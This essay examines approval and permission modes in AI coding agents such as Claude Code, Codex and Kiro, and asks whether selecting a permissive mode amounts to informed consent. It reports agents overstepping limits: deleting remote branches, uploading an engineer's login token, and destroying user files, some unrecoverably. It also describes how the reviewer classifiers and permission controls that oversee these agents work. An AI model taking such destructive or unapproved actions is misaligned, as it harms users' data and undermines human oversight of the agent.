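# Approval Modes in AI Agents and Whether Choosing One Is Consent

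## How approval modes work and what consent requires

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. Coding agents read and edit the files of a software project, run commands and connect to outside services. Browser and computer-use agents click and type in web pages and ordinary applications. Any of these agents can delete files, send out private data or publish unfinished work, so their developers provide an approval mode, a setting that determines which actions the agent can take without asking the user.

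In per-action approval, the agent asks the user before most actions that change something. In a permissive mode, it takes most actions without asking. Some permissive modes, called reviewer modes, use a second AI model to allow or block actions in the user's place. A bypass mode turns off the prompts without replacing them.

When an agent in a permissive mode destroys something its user cared about, an obvious reply is that the user chose the mode. This reply assumes that choosing a mode means consenting to what follows, including losses the user never imagined. Judging that assumption requires knowing what users choose when they select a mode, which varies widely between products and even between sessions of the same product.

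### One request in three modes

Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes six modes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. In `acceptEdits` mode, it edits files and runs common file commands without asking. In `plan` mode, it explores and writes a proposal but leaves the source files alone. In `auto` mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The `dontAsk` mode refuses any action that would otherwise need the user's approval, so only actions approved beforehand go ahead. The `bypassPermissions` mode runs everything, so Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent cannot affect the rest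 of the computer.

The number of prompts is a poor guide to how much freedom an agent has. `dontAsk` rarely prompts the user, but it is one of the strictest of the six modes.

Suppose a user opens the folder of a small website and types "tidy this project and publish it". The agent will probably read the files, reformat some, delete a folder that looks unused, send the changes to the shared repository (a "push") and put the new version on the live site (a "deploy"). The table shows how three modes handle each step. The entries for auto mode are based on the default blocks listed in the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

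| Step | Manual (per-action approval) | Auto (reviewer mode) | `bypassPermissions` (bypass mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the files | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Reformat source files | Prompt to the user | Usually runs | Runs |
| Delete the old folder | Prompt to the user | Block, if the files existed before the session and nobody could recover them | Runs |
| Push to the usual repository | Prompt to the user | Usually runs; a force push, which overwrites the shared history, meets a block | Runs |
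| Deploy to the live site | Prompt to the user | Block by default | Runs |

In Manual mode the user answers at least four prompts, and probably many more, since each edited file can trigger its own. None of them clarifies what the user meant by "publish", but the last one shows the user the deploy command before it runs.

Auto mode may never prompt the user, or may do so only late in the job. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent usually responds to a block by looking for a safer route or asking for the go-ahead, and three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back the manual prompts. Several of the default blocks lift only when the user has named the new destination for a push, the resource to destroy, or the sensitive details to send and the person to receive them. The instruction "publish it" names none of these, so someone has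 to interpret it, and in auto mode a model does so first. The mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so a user who gave this vague instruction is less likely to be asked where to publish.

Under `bypassPermissions`, the whole sequence runs without a prompt, so the user made their last decision before the agent had read any files. A few actions still trigger a prompt in every mode, but an ordinary deploy is not one of them.

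### Other agents draw the line elsewhere

OpenAI's *Sandbox*, as it stood in May 2026, describes two controls in Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox sets a technical boundary around what the agent can reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask before crossing it. The common sandbox settings are `read-only`, `workspace-write` (the agent may edit files and run routine commands inside the project) and `danger-full-access`. The common approval policies are `untrusted` (prompts for any command outside a trusted set), `on-request` (prompts when the agent needs to leave the sandbox) and `never` (no prompts).

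Users can combine the two settings freely. Pairing `never` with `read-only` gives an agent that cannot change anything and never asks for approval. Pairing `never` with `danger-full-access` gives a bypass mode, which Codex also offers under the flag `--yolo`. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for projects under version control, where earlier versions of a file survive, and starting in `read-only` for other folders.

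Under the recommended pairing, the agent does the tidying without a prompt, including deleting the unused folder, because the folder is inside the workspace. Publishing needs network access, which the sandbox blocks by default, so the agent stops and asks. A user can send such requests to a reviewer model instead (OpenAI calls this Auto-review), but it reviews only actions that would have needed approval anyway, so neither a person nor a model reviews the deletion. Anthropic's classifier, which works from a list of risky kinds of action, would probably block the deletion. Two users who each chose a mode that reviews actions for them have therefore accepted different risks to the same folder.

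Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, used to offer three options: approve every action, write custom permission rules, or turn on `trust-all-tools`, a bypass mode. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a new reviewer mode for actions that a user's own rules don't decide. A model runs the actions it rates safe, blocks those it rates unsafe, and passes the doubtful ones to the user. In a one-week sample of use inside Amazon, rules decided around 70% of actions, and the reviewer passed about 2% of the rest to a person, or roughly six in every thousand actions overall.

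In a browser, the same request involves no visible command, because publishing is a click on a web page. When Claude Code controls Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, the same classifier applies, and auto mode by default blocks browser actions that could send page content, cookies or login details to a different site. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work outside programming, has its own permission modes. In the September documentation, its tab in the desktop app shows no mode selector until someone enables a second mode for the account. For business customers, even the step from chatbot to agent is becoming automatic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) describes a merged product in which a conversation starts as a chat and moves into an agent session, inside an isolated cloud sandbox, when the task needs code or files. A person can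 reach that session without seeing anything that looks like a choice of mode.

### How a user comes to be in a permissive mode

"Choosing" a mode can mean several different acts. At one end, a Claude Code user types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` when starting the program. The flag's name includes a warning, and hardly anyone types it by accident.

Other ways of changing modes take less effort. Pressing Shift+Tab cycles through the modes, with no confirmation on reaching auto mode. When a shell command needs approval in Manual mode, the prompt can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves that command and changes the rules for everything after it. Approving a plan works similarly. The option to go ahead also moves the session into auto mode, or into bypass mode if the user had made that available at the start, but the user who clicks it is mostly thinking about the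 plan. The user can instead choose to approve the plan and then review each edit by hand.

A user can also enter a mode without doing anything, because a new session starts in the developer's default mode. The first time this puts a terminal session into auto mode, Claude Code shows a one-time notice at the top of the session with a link to the documentation. Users who had saved a different default get a one-time question about switching, and keep their setting if they decline.

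For a short time in July 2026, Claude Code even treated a user's silence as an answer. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, traces this to version 2.1.198, which started a sixty-second timer whenever the agent asked the user a question. If no answer came, the agent carried on. Anthropic soon made the timer optional, and the release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* list the change. The timer applied to the agent's questions about direction, not to permission prompts, but a user who stepped away for a minute could still return to find that the agent had continued without them.

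### Standing approvals

Even in Manual mode, a user does not have to approve every action individually. A prompt for a shell command offers a "don't ask again" option, and a settings file can hold allow-rules that permit whole groups of commands. Choosing that option or adding such a rule gives standing approval, which is permission given once for a class of later actions.

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that begins by running Python. This rule looks far narrower than allowing every command, but it permits nearly as much, because a Python program can delete files, open network connections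 and launch other programs. A user could easily write it to stop the prompts for a test script and never learn what else it allows.

The software helps the pile grow. Anthropic added a command to Claude Code that scans past sessions for common read-only actions and proposes a list to pre-approve. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026, found approval prompts in 15 of them, and observed that "always allow" clicks only ever widen what an agent may do, with no principled mechanism for narrowing it again. (Their finding that none of the products relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent no longer holds, as auto mode and its rivals show.)

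Auto mode partly corrects for this. While it is on, Claude Code suspends allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules return when the user switches to another mode. If a cautious user with an old rule allowing Python switches from auto mode to Manual, Python commands can therefore run without a classifier check or an approval prompt.

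The effect of a setting can also change after the user has chosen it. According to Anthropic's changelog, on 9 November 2026 Claude Code stopped prompting users about tool calls by "mods" (small add-ons to the program), even where the user had written a rule requiring a prompt. The same release let mods that the agent writes turn on without asking in auto and bypass modes. Rules that forbid an action still apply. A user who had relied on an "always ask me first" rule since the summer would have had to read the changelog to learn that the rule now had an exception.

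### How common permissive settings are

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. In a one-week sample, Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of interactive command-line sessions in Kiro started with `trust-all-tools` on.

These are the vendors' own figures, and each vendor published them while promoting a reviewer mode as the remedy. The 25% and the 13.4% are shares of sessions, so one developer who opens thirty sessions a day counts as much as thirty developers who open one each. The 62% is a share of people, but it groups someone who once let a test command run unchecked with someone who runs every job that way. None of the figures separates bypass sessions inside a sealed container, where Anthropic recommends the mode, from sessions on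 a laptop with passwords and client files.

Even so, the error would have to be very large for permissive settings to be rare. A great many users have turned off the prompts, whatever they are agreeing to by doing so.

### From opt-in to default

Auto mode was opt-in at launch. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Auto Mode* dates the launch to 24 March 2026, and Anthropic's notes for that week, *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026), list the feature as a research preview. It came first to the Team plan, a subscription for organisations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reports that an administrator had to approve it. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the developer then had to start the program with a special flag and switch to the mode manually. The default at the time required approval for every file write and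 shell command, and Anthropic called it "purposefully conservative".

A later release dropped the flag. On 14 August, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) writes that he had moved his own work to auto mode in June and accepted responsibility for any mishap. After the August change, he writes, the mode was "no longer a choice but a starting point", including for people who had never thought about it. Vonk is a single practitioner writing on his company's blog, but the distinction he draws is real. The argument that "you chose it" fits his June decision much better than it fits a session that someone else started in auto mode by default after the August change.

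The Enterprise plan for large companies at first kept auto mode optional, to give administrators time to review it. But according to the current documentation, from version 2.1.283 auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. By 23 November, Ganglani (2026) was warning teams in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that a routine update might have loosened their oversight without anyone approving the change.

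The change also extends beyond programmers. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Since 4 November, the setup assistant for developers building agents on Anthropic's platform has given a new agent's built-in tools a policy labelled "Judge risky actions", unless the developer says otherwise.

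Kiro launched its reviewer mode, "Approve for me", on 10 November and left it off unless users turn it on. Reviewer modes are spreading across the industry, but so far it is mainly Anthropic that has silently changed the default.

The most recent step, Claude Ship, appeared in late November and applies to a later checkpoint. It lets Claude approve changes to a team's code under a policy the team writes in plain language. With the right settings, a change can reach the main code with no person touching it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). In September, auto mode blocked merging a change by default if no human had approved it. A written policy can now replace that approval, though Anthropic advises teams to begin in a mode that only observes.

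### What consent requires

Vendors describe these settings as forms of permission. OpenAI refers to routine work "within the boundary you already approved", and Anthropic writes in its launch post that Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf". One setting is named "Approve for me". Whether this language fits depends on what consent is, and the most developed account of consent comes from medical ethics.

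The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* presents consent as a relation in which one person, A, consents to another, B, doing something to A, under a certain description. Such consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong A, as when a patient agrees to an intimate examination.

Whether someone has consented to an act can depend on how the act is described. In the encyclopedia's example, a man who consents to a physician's touch as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for another purpose. Similarly, the website's owner may have agreed to "publishing the site". If the project folder also holds a list of customers' addresses, the command that publishes the site may publish the list too, and it is far from obvious that she agreed to that. However, Anthropic's table of what runs without asking lists only "Everything" for bypass mode, and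 someone who accepts that description seems to have excluded nothing.

The other two places in the relation, A and B, are harder to fill than in a clinic. Software may not qualify as B, since a program is not usually the sort of thing that can wrong anyone. The company that supplies it is a likelier candidate, but it did not pick the particular command. A can also be hard to identify. Garner Health, which Anthropic cites as a satisfied customer, set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees through central settings, so an employee there works under a choice that somebody else made. The customers on the address list chose nothing, so no setting of the owner's can amount to *their* consent.

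Consent has this permissive force only when it is valid, meaning that the person gave it with enough information, understanding, freedom and capacity.

Consent requires information, but no one can disclose every fact, so the law has developed rival standards for how much is enough. Under one standard, people must be told what professionals in the field customarily mention. Under another, they must be told what a reasonable person would find pertinent, and under a third, what the particular person would want to know, given her aims. The choice of standard matters for software because a warning that satisfies most developers may omit the one fact that a shopkeeper with a customer list would have cared about. Medical ethicists generally accept that a patient can give informed consent to a new treatment before all its side effects are known. This precedent counts against the view that an unforeseen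 loss automatically falls outside what a user agreed to.

**Understanding.** People do not always understand what they are told. Participants in medical trials often sign the consent form without realising that they may receive a placebo. Longer forms can reduce understanding because the full list of risks is hard to take in. The September page on Claude Code's modes has the same problem, with dozens of default blocks, many listed with the version number from which they apply. Some philosophers hold that consent requires actual understanding. Others think it is enough that the person had a fair opportunity to understand and that nobody deceived her. A user who dismissed the notice about auto mode without reading it has consented on the second view but may well not have on the first.

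**Voluntariness.** Coercion and controlling manipulation undermine consent. Nobody coerces a developer into bypass mode, but how much the choice reveals depends on the alternatives. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) acknowledges that before auto mode, a user tired of prompts could either configure a sandbox, which took constant upkeep, or skip permissions altogether. Price also affects the choice. Kiro charges users for each action it sends to its reviewer model, while Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on several plans for the classifier a week before making it the default.

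Consent requires **capacity**, meaning that the person must be able to make the decision. An adult at a keyboard nearly always can, and this condition causes the least trouble of the four here, but it raises a question about unattended work. Nuro, another of Anthropic's showcase customers, runs research agents in auto mode overnight. If a decision comes up while the user is asleep, the user can't clarify the instruction or withdraw it. Any consent that covers the decision was given the evening before, when the choice had not yet arisen.

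Consent also needs some outward expression, which is a problem for defaults. A signature is enough, and so is staying quiet while a nurse approaches with a syringe, because everyone involved knows what the silence means. Critics argue that where no such convention exists, it is false to say that a silent person has agreed. Defenders of opt-out schemes, such as those for organ donation, can make the more careful claim that the person would have agreed if asked. That may well be true of most people who now start in auto mode, but a claim about what they would have done doesn't support telling one of them, after a loss, that she chose auto mode.

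Suppose the owner of the website started in auto mode because her session opened that way, typed her one line, and found the next morning that the classifier had let the deploy through and the customer list was public. People would disagree about whether anything she did permitted that. Some would say it did, because she had the notice, the documentation and a key to switch the mode off, and consent requires nothing more of an adult. Others would say that she knew too little for the choice to count, or that she consented only to what her request called for. Another view is modelled on medical research, where people agree to a range of future uses on condition that someone oversees them. Still others would say the agent should have stopped before the deploy and asked her, whatever mode she was in.

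## The case that choosing a permissive mode is valid consent

A defender of permissive modes would tell the website's owner that the risk was hers to take. On this view, a competent adult who has been warned and still chooses to work without prompts has decided how to run her own affairs. A vendor that keeps making her confirm that decision is paternalistic, because it overrides her judgment for her own good.

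The vendors' own language tends to support this view. Anthropic calls bypass mode "unsafe in most situations" but still offers it. It asks users of auto mode to keep the remaining risk in mind and decide which tasks to run unattended. It also concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### Sovereignty over one's own affairs

The classic statement of this position comes from John Stuart Mill, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Medical ethicists who follow Mill usually give the practical reason that a patient tends to be the best judge of her own good and cares about it more than her doctor does. This reason also applies well to software. The user knows whether she has another copy of a folder, and whether missing tonight's deadline would be worse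 than having to rebuild the site, but Anthropic cannot see either.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg holds that the state may prevent conduct that harms only the person engaging in it when that conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary". A patient's refusal of a safe operation because he has misread a medical fact might meet that test, but a developer's decision to type `--dangerously-skip-permissions` almost certainly does not. Feinberg was writing about states, and a prompt is much milder than a ban, but defenders think both cases are settled by whether the choice is substantially nonvoluntary.

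Defenders can also point out that the user is consenting to changes to her files, not her body. Much of medicine's strictness about consent reflects the special standing of the body, and we ask for far less when people deal with their property. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, points out that she can sell you her laptop without understanding what you plan to do with it or what risks and benefits the sale carries. If that sale is valid, letting a program rearrange the laptop's files looks like a smaller step. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a seller at least knows that she will no longer have the laptop.

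This kind of sovereignty covers only what belongs to the user. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) defends a principle of delegation, under which a person entitled to use an online service may normally use it through an agent. The principle is aimed at websites that block agents, but the reasoning applies here too. The agent needs no new entitlement because it is only the user's means of exercising one she already has, so she cannot give it an entitlement she lacks. The argument from sovereignty is therefore strongest for a developer's own side project, and it does little to justify what happened to the customers whose addresses ended up on the website.

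### A fair opportunity to understand

Whether it matters that the owner never read the documentation depends on what consent is for. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two senses of informed consent: an autonomous authorization by the patient or research subject, and whatever satisfies an institution's rules. If consent has to be an autonomous authorization, it is doubtful that an owner who has no idea what she is authorizing has consented.

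The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that, in many areas of life, how well a person chose matters less than whether she had the opportunity to choose well. If a doctor explains a treatment clearly and the patient doesn't bother to listen, it seems odd to blame the doctor for the patient's ignorance.

Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, applies this kind of reasoning to medical trials. He thinks the usual view confuses an aspiration, that participants should understand what researchers tell them, with a minimum standard, and makes researchers wholly responsible for producing that understanding. His main worry is that if misunderstanding made consent invalid, many otherwise ethical trials would have to stop. Miller and Wertheimer, in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, argue that researchers need fair notice of when they may treat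 a participant's consent as valid, and that there are reasonable limits on how much they must do to make sure the participant has understood.

Misunderstanding is common in medicine, which strengthens these arguments. *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) cites a study of American cancer patients in which 64% failed to recognise that joining a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If so many patients misunderstand a trial after a formal consent process, requiring full understanding would invalidate users' consent to nearly every setting in every program.

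Millum and Bromwich also explain how someone can consent to a risk she has never heard of. They imagine a drug with four risks. One researcher knows of only two, discloses both, and warns that there may be others. A second researcher knows of three, but discloses the same two and gives the same warning. The participants in the two trials understand the same things, yet only the first group's consent seems valid, because the second researcher withheld a risk she knew about.

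This helps defenders of permissive modes deal with unforeseen losses, but it also requires the vendor to disclose the risks. Anthropic has published examples from its internal incident log, including an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and one that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. This counts as disclosure, but it appears in an engineering post rather than where users turn on auto mode.

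### Choosing not to know

Some users would decline the information even if the vendor offered it. The website's owner may not want to learn what a force push is. Defenders reply that she has a right to be informed before she consents, not a duty, so she can waive the explanation, just as many patients ask their doctors to skip the details and decide for them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia treats some waivers as easier to accept than others. A patient who says "decide for me unless I ask to take over again" keeps control. A permissive mode is similar, because the user can return to per-action approval whenever she likes. Some philosophers go further and hold that consent is valid even when a patient knows she understands poorly and prefers to go ahead anyway.

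Medical ethicists are warier of a patient who gives her doctor full discretion, and some rights, such as the right to leave a clinical trial, seem impossible to waive. A user can leave a permissive mode at any time, but leaving does not restore a folder the agent has already deleted, so she can revoke her waiver only for actions the agent has not yet taken.

### When switching the prompts off is reasonable

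Defenders say that users weigh convenience against risk. A simple calculation shows what the weighing involves. Suppose a user answers *N* prompts a day, each taking *t* hours of her attention, and values an hour at *w*. Let *p* be the daily chance of a serious loss that the prompts would have prevented, and *L* the size of that loss. On average, she gains by switching the prompts off when

*N* × *t* × *w* > *p* × *L*

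The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose she answers 120 prompts a day at ten seconds each and values her time at $60 an hour. The prompts take 20 minutes and cost her $20 a day. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, she breaks even at a loss of $20,000.

| Invented user | Loss (*L*) | Average loss per day without prompts | Time saved per day | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist working in a container | $200 | $0.20 | $20 | Prompts off |
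| Freelancer with nightly backups | $3,000 | $3 | $20 | Prompts off |
| Researcher with the only copy of her data | $50,000 | $50 | $20 | Prompts on |

The hypothetical workload of 120 prompts a day is plausible. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so over a five-day week they would see about one prompt every two minutes.

If each unreviewed action carries the same small risk, doubling the actions doubles both the time saved and the danger, so the number of prompts, *N*, does not affect the comparison. The freelancer and the researcher differ in *L*, and Mill's point holds up well here because the user is usually the only person who knows how bad the loss would be.

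An unrecoverable loss increases *L* and also ends any later savings. Over 250 working days, the invented users each save about 83 hours, worth $5,000, and run a 22% chance of at least one loss that prompts would have prevented. The freelancer can lose $3,000 once and still finish the year ahead. But an average over many days is a poor guide for someone whose business would close after a single loss. She has to decide whether saving 83 hours is worth a 22% chance of losing her business.

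The calculation also depends on her reading the prompts. Suppose the agent attempts a ruinous command on one day in 500 and the researcher catches half of them, which gives the 1 in 1,000 in the table. If she grows tired and catches only one in ten, the prompts prevent an average of $10 a day in losses but cost her $20 a day. By the formula, she should switch them off. But her average loss would be $100 a day without them and $90 with them, so neither mode makes sense until she copies her data somewhere the agent cannot reach.

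Real losses are often permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports with enough detail to tell whether recovery was possible, 40% described unrecoverable harm, including 23% with total data loss. These shares probably overstate how often a typical mishap is permanent, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they quickly restored. They also can't be used to estimate *p*, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. Backups can restore deleted files, but they can't undo the leak of a password.

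### What experienced users do

Experienced users choose permissive modes more often than new users do, which is evidence that the choice isn't a beginner's mistake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Per-action approval was the default then, so most of these people had changed a setting, and they chose their mode as much as anyone does.

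More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It describes this gradual shift as "a steady accumulation of trust" and argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

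Some evidence suggests that this trust is earned. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic's employees know far more about the product than most of its customers.

The same curves have other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the old default pushed newcomers towards approving everything. Part of the rise in interruptions is almost automatic, because users who turn off prompts can no longer object at the prompt and have to interrupt instead. Selection may also play a part, because reaching 750 sessions in the roughly five months before the study appeared took about five sessions a day, and such keen users may have been more willing to drop the prompts from the start.

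The reasons users interrupt are also less reassuring than the rate. In the study's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. They were steering the work, and some were presumably impatient, but few of the common reasons suggest that they were watching for danger. Even a user who was watching would be too late to interrupt a deletion that finishes in under a second.

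Data from outside Anthropic show a similar pattern. In the Claude Code sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) covers, users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after roughly 46% of their requests to the agent. The rate of pushback was about the same when users left all the code-writing to the agent. These users were plainly paying attention to the results, but the data don't show whether they had thought about what the agent might destroy along the way.

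Habit could produce much the same pattern. In August 2026, Anthropic took users' 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many click through by reflex. A user who turns off prompts she had stopped reading saves herself some clicking, but she has not necessarily come to trust the agent. Knowing whether experienced users keep the prompts on when the stakes are high would help distinguish trust from habit, but the study doesn't report this for Claude Code. The closest evidence comes from agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, where some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Complexity is not the same as risk, but one would not expect this pattern from users who save their attention for dangerous work.

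The study is therefore good evidence that many users who know the product well prefer to work without prompts, but much weaker evidence that they know the risk they are taking.

### Users who know the name but not the risks

Suppose a user switches to auto mode knowing only that it "stops the nagging". On Millum and Bromwich's account, she must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. She meets the first two conditions, but it is doubtful that she meets the third, because she knows that she will see fewer prompts but not what the agent will do to her files.

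Sreenivasan's argument supports her less than it seems to. In Bromwich's reconstruction, Sreenivasan restricts it to trials that have passed ethics review, are beyond the earliest phase of testing, and offer participants themselves more expected benefit than risk. Ignorance does little harm in these trials because someone else has already protected the participants' interests. Bromwich objects that hardly any trials qualify, since research usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies that carry risk without benefiting the participant.

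A similar objection applies to permissive modes. Switching off the prompts is a good trade-off for the hypothetical freelancer but a bad one for the researcher. A user who doesn't know the risks can't tell which of them she resembles, and no ethics committee has checked for her.

The defenders' best reply appeals again to the user's sovereignty. The most important fact is whether she has another copy of her files, which was never in the vendor's documentation and which she can check herself. This is a fair reply to a user who knows that the agent can delete files outside version control. It is weaker when the user doesn't know this, and how many users don't know depends on whether people take in warnings and defaults.

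Sreenivasan also has a bolder reply. We accept an ignorant refusal to join a trial, so he asks why an ignorant agreement should count for less when an independent review has found the trial favourable to participants. Bromwich answers that someone who refuses out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has wronged her. If she agrees, she gives up a protection. Likewise, an uninformed user loses some time by keeping the prompts on, but may lose her files by switching them off.

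### Users who never chose

The position is harder to defend for people who started in auto mode because it was the default. The fair-opportunity view requires less understanding, but it still requires consent to be voluntary. Even Millum and Bromwich, who require much less understanding than the usual view does, hold that a person must know she is consenting. A user who mistook the notice for a product announcement did not know she was consenting.

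Defenders can point out that opting out is easy, since a user can switch modes with Shift+Tab. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argued for gentle defaults in public policy, hold that such defaults respect a person's sovereignty as long as she can easily opt out. But easy opt-out doesn't show that the user chose the default, only that she was free to change it.

A second reply is that the default needed little consent. Doctors need less consent when an intervention is safe, and Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. If this is right, the new default may well be a good decision. But the vendor made that decision on the ground that it knows what is safer for its users, so a defender who began by objecting to paternalism cannot easily rely on this reply.

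Defenders can fairly add that no one chose the old default either. Every session has to start in some mode, and per-action approval burdened people who had never asked for it. This is a good answer to the complaint that Anthropic had no right to change the default, but it doesn't show that users agreed to either default. A consistent defender should probably limit the claim of consent to people who picked the mode themselves. That includes Vonk, who switched deliberately, but it includes the website's owner only if staying in a mode after seeing the notice counts as picking it. A court would instead ask whether she had assumed the risk.

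## The case that the choice is too uninformed to count

Critics of the consent claim can easily argue that a user who never noticed the default did not agree to it. Their case is harder to make about Vonk, who switched to auto mode on purpose and accepted responsibility for any mishap. They argue that even a choice like his falls short of consent, because nobody who selects a permissive mode knows what the agent will do, and because working without the mode can be so tiresome that the user is barely free to refuse it.

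### What the setting describes

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) that consent to an act under one description does not extend to whatever that description implies or the act causes. Some parents at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, had agreed to the removal of tissue and objected when they learned that the hospital had taken organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were right that they had never agreed to the removal of organs.

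A user who chooses a permissive mode has consented to very little, because she has told the agent not to ask but has said nothing about the work itself. Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, treat consent as a way of setting aside particular obligations "in controlled and specific ways". On that account, a website owner who switches off the prompts sets aside the obligation to ask her. The setting didn't mention folders, so whether she also gives up her objection to losing one is a separate question.

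Defenders can reply that her request, "tidy this project and publish it", supplies the description, since deleting an unused folder is one way of tidying. But the request gives only a goal, and the mode just removes the questions, so neither describes the steps in between, where things go wrong. Bypass mode is described as "Everything", but O'Neill warns that consent can be too vague to justify an action. A user who accepts "everything" may not have pictured any particular action.

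Privacy law offers a parallel. Solove (2024) recounts in *Murky Consent* that American law once required a customer's consent each time a company disclosed which video she had watched. Netflix lobbied for a change, and Congress allowed one standing approval to cover everything she watched for two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran, whom Solove cites, argues that people then share more than they expect to. A customer is more likely to think about a particular film if she is asked about it alone, whereas someone approving two years of disclosures at once may forget that there are some films she would rather keep private.

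O'Neill calls complete specificity an illusion, because a description can always include more detail, and she thinks long rows of tick boxes backfire, so she does not conclude that people should be asked about everything. She cares that nobody deceives or coerces the person, which people can check for themselves if they can get more information on demand and withdraw their consent easily. She also rejects the view that consent matters because it expresses autonomy, since consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices as much as reflective ones. Wilson (2007), in *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, accepts that criticism but finds her alternative inadequate.

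A user who turned on auto mode out of laziness still meets O'Neill's standard fairly well, because the documentation is a click away and she can switch back with Shift+Tab. The critics therefore need to show that she lacks something no documentation could give her.

### Radical ignorance

Steinberg (2024), in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, argues that informed consent to some AI systems is impossible. These systems can change over time, so nobody can know at the moment of consent how they will work later, a condition Steinberg calls radical ignorance.

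When the website's owner presses Enter, there may be no settled fact yet about whether the agent will delete her folder. That depends on what the agent finds in the files, on what its earlier commands return, and partly on chance. Even an engineer at Anthropic could not look up the answer for her. This differs from more familiar kinds of ignorance. A vendor that hides a known risk could disclose it, and further trials can reveal a new drug's unknown side effects because the drug stays the same.

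*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop where thirty experts discussed such problems. It describes agents as non-deterministic and sensitive to context, and notes that one instruction can set off a long chain of dependent actions. It also argues that without explicit boundaries on what an agent may do, an organization cannot tell when the agent has overstepped. These are expert judgments rather than measurements, but the point about long chains is hard to dispute.

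Coding agents only partly fit Steinberg's definition. The model in a coding agent does not normally rewrite itself during a task. However, Claude Code can now extend itself with mods, and an update can change what a setting does, so a user who once understood her approval mode may be wrong about it a few months later.

Users also aren't completely ignorant of what an agent might do. Nobody can list its future actions, but Anthropic can list kinds of action, and its default blocks are effectively such a list. A user who reads it learns that an agent might delete files or overwrite shared history, but not how likely that is. Solove makes the same complaint about privacy notices, which can state the type of data and the purpose of using it but leave out the risk of harm. He has studied privacy for more than 25 years and describes his own privacy decisions as based on "a wild guess".

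Users' lack of information weakens the calculation that made switching off the prompts look reasonable. That calculation depends on *p*, the daily chance of a serious loss that the prompts would have prevented, and no user has a reliable figure for it. Even Vonk, who knows the tools well, had to guess. Users do know, however, how much time they will save today. Solove observes that people find it hard to turn down an immediate benefit to avoid an uncertain future harm, and a permissive mode presents them with this choice.

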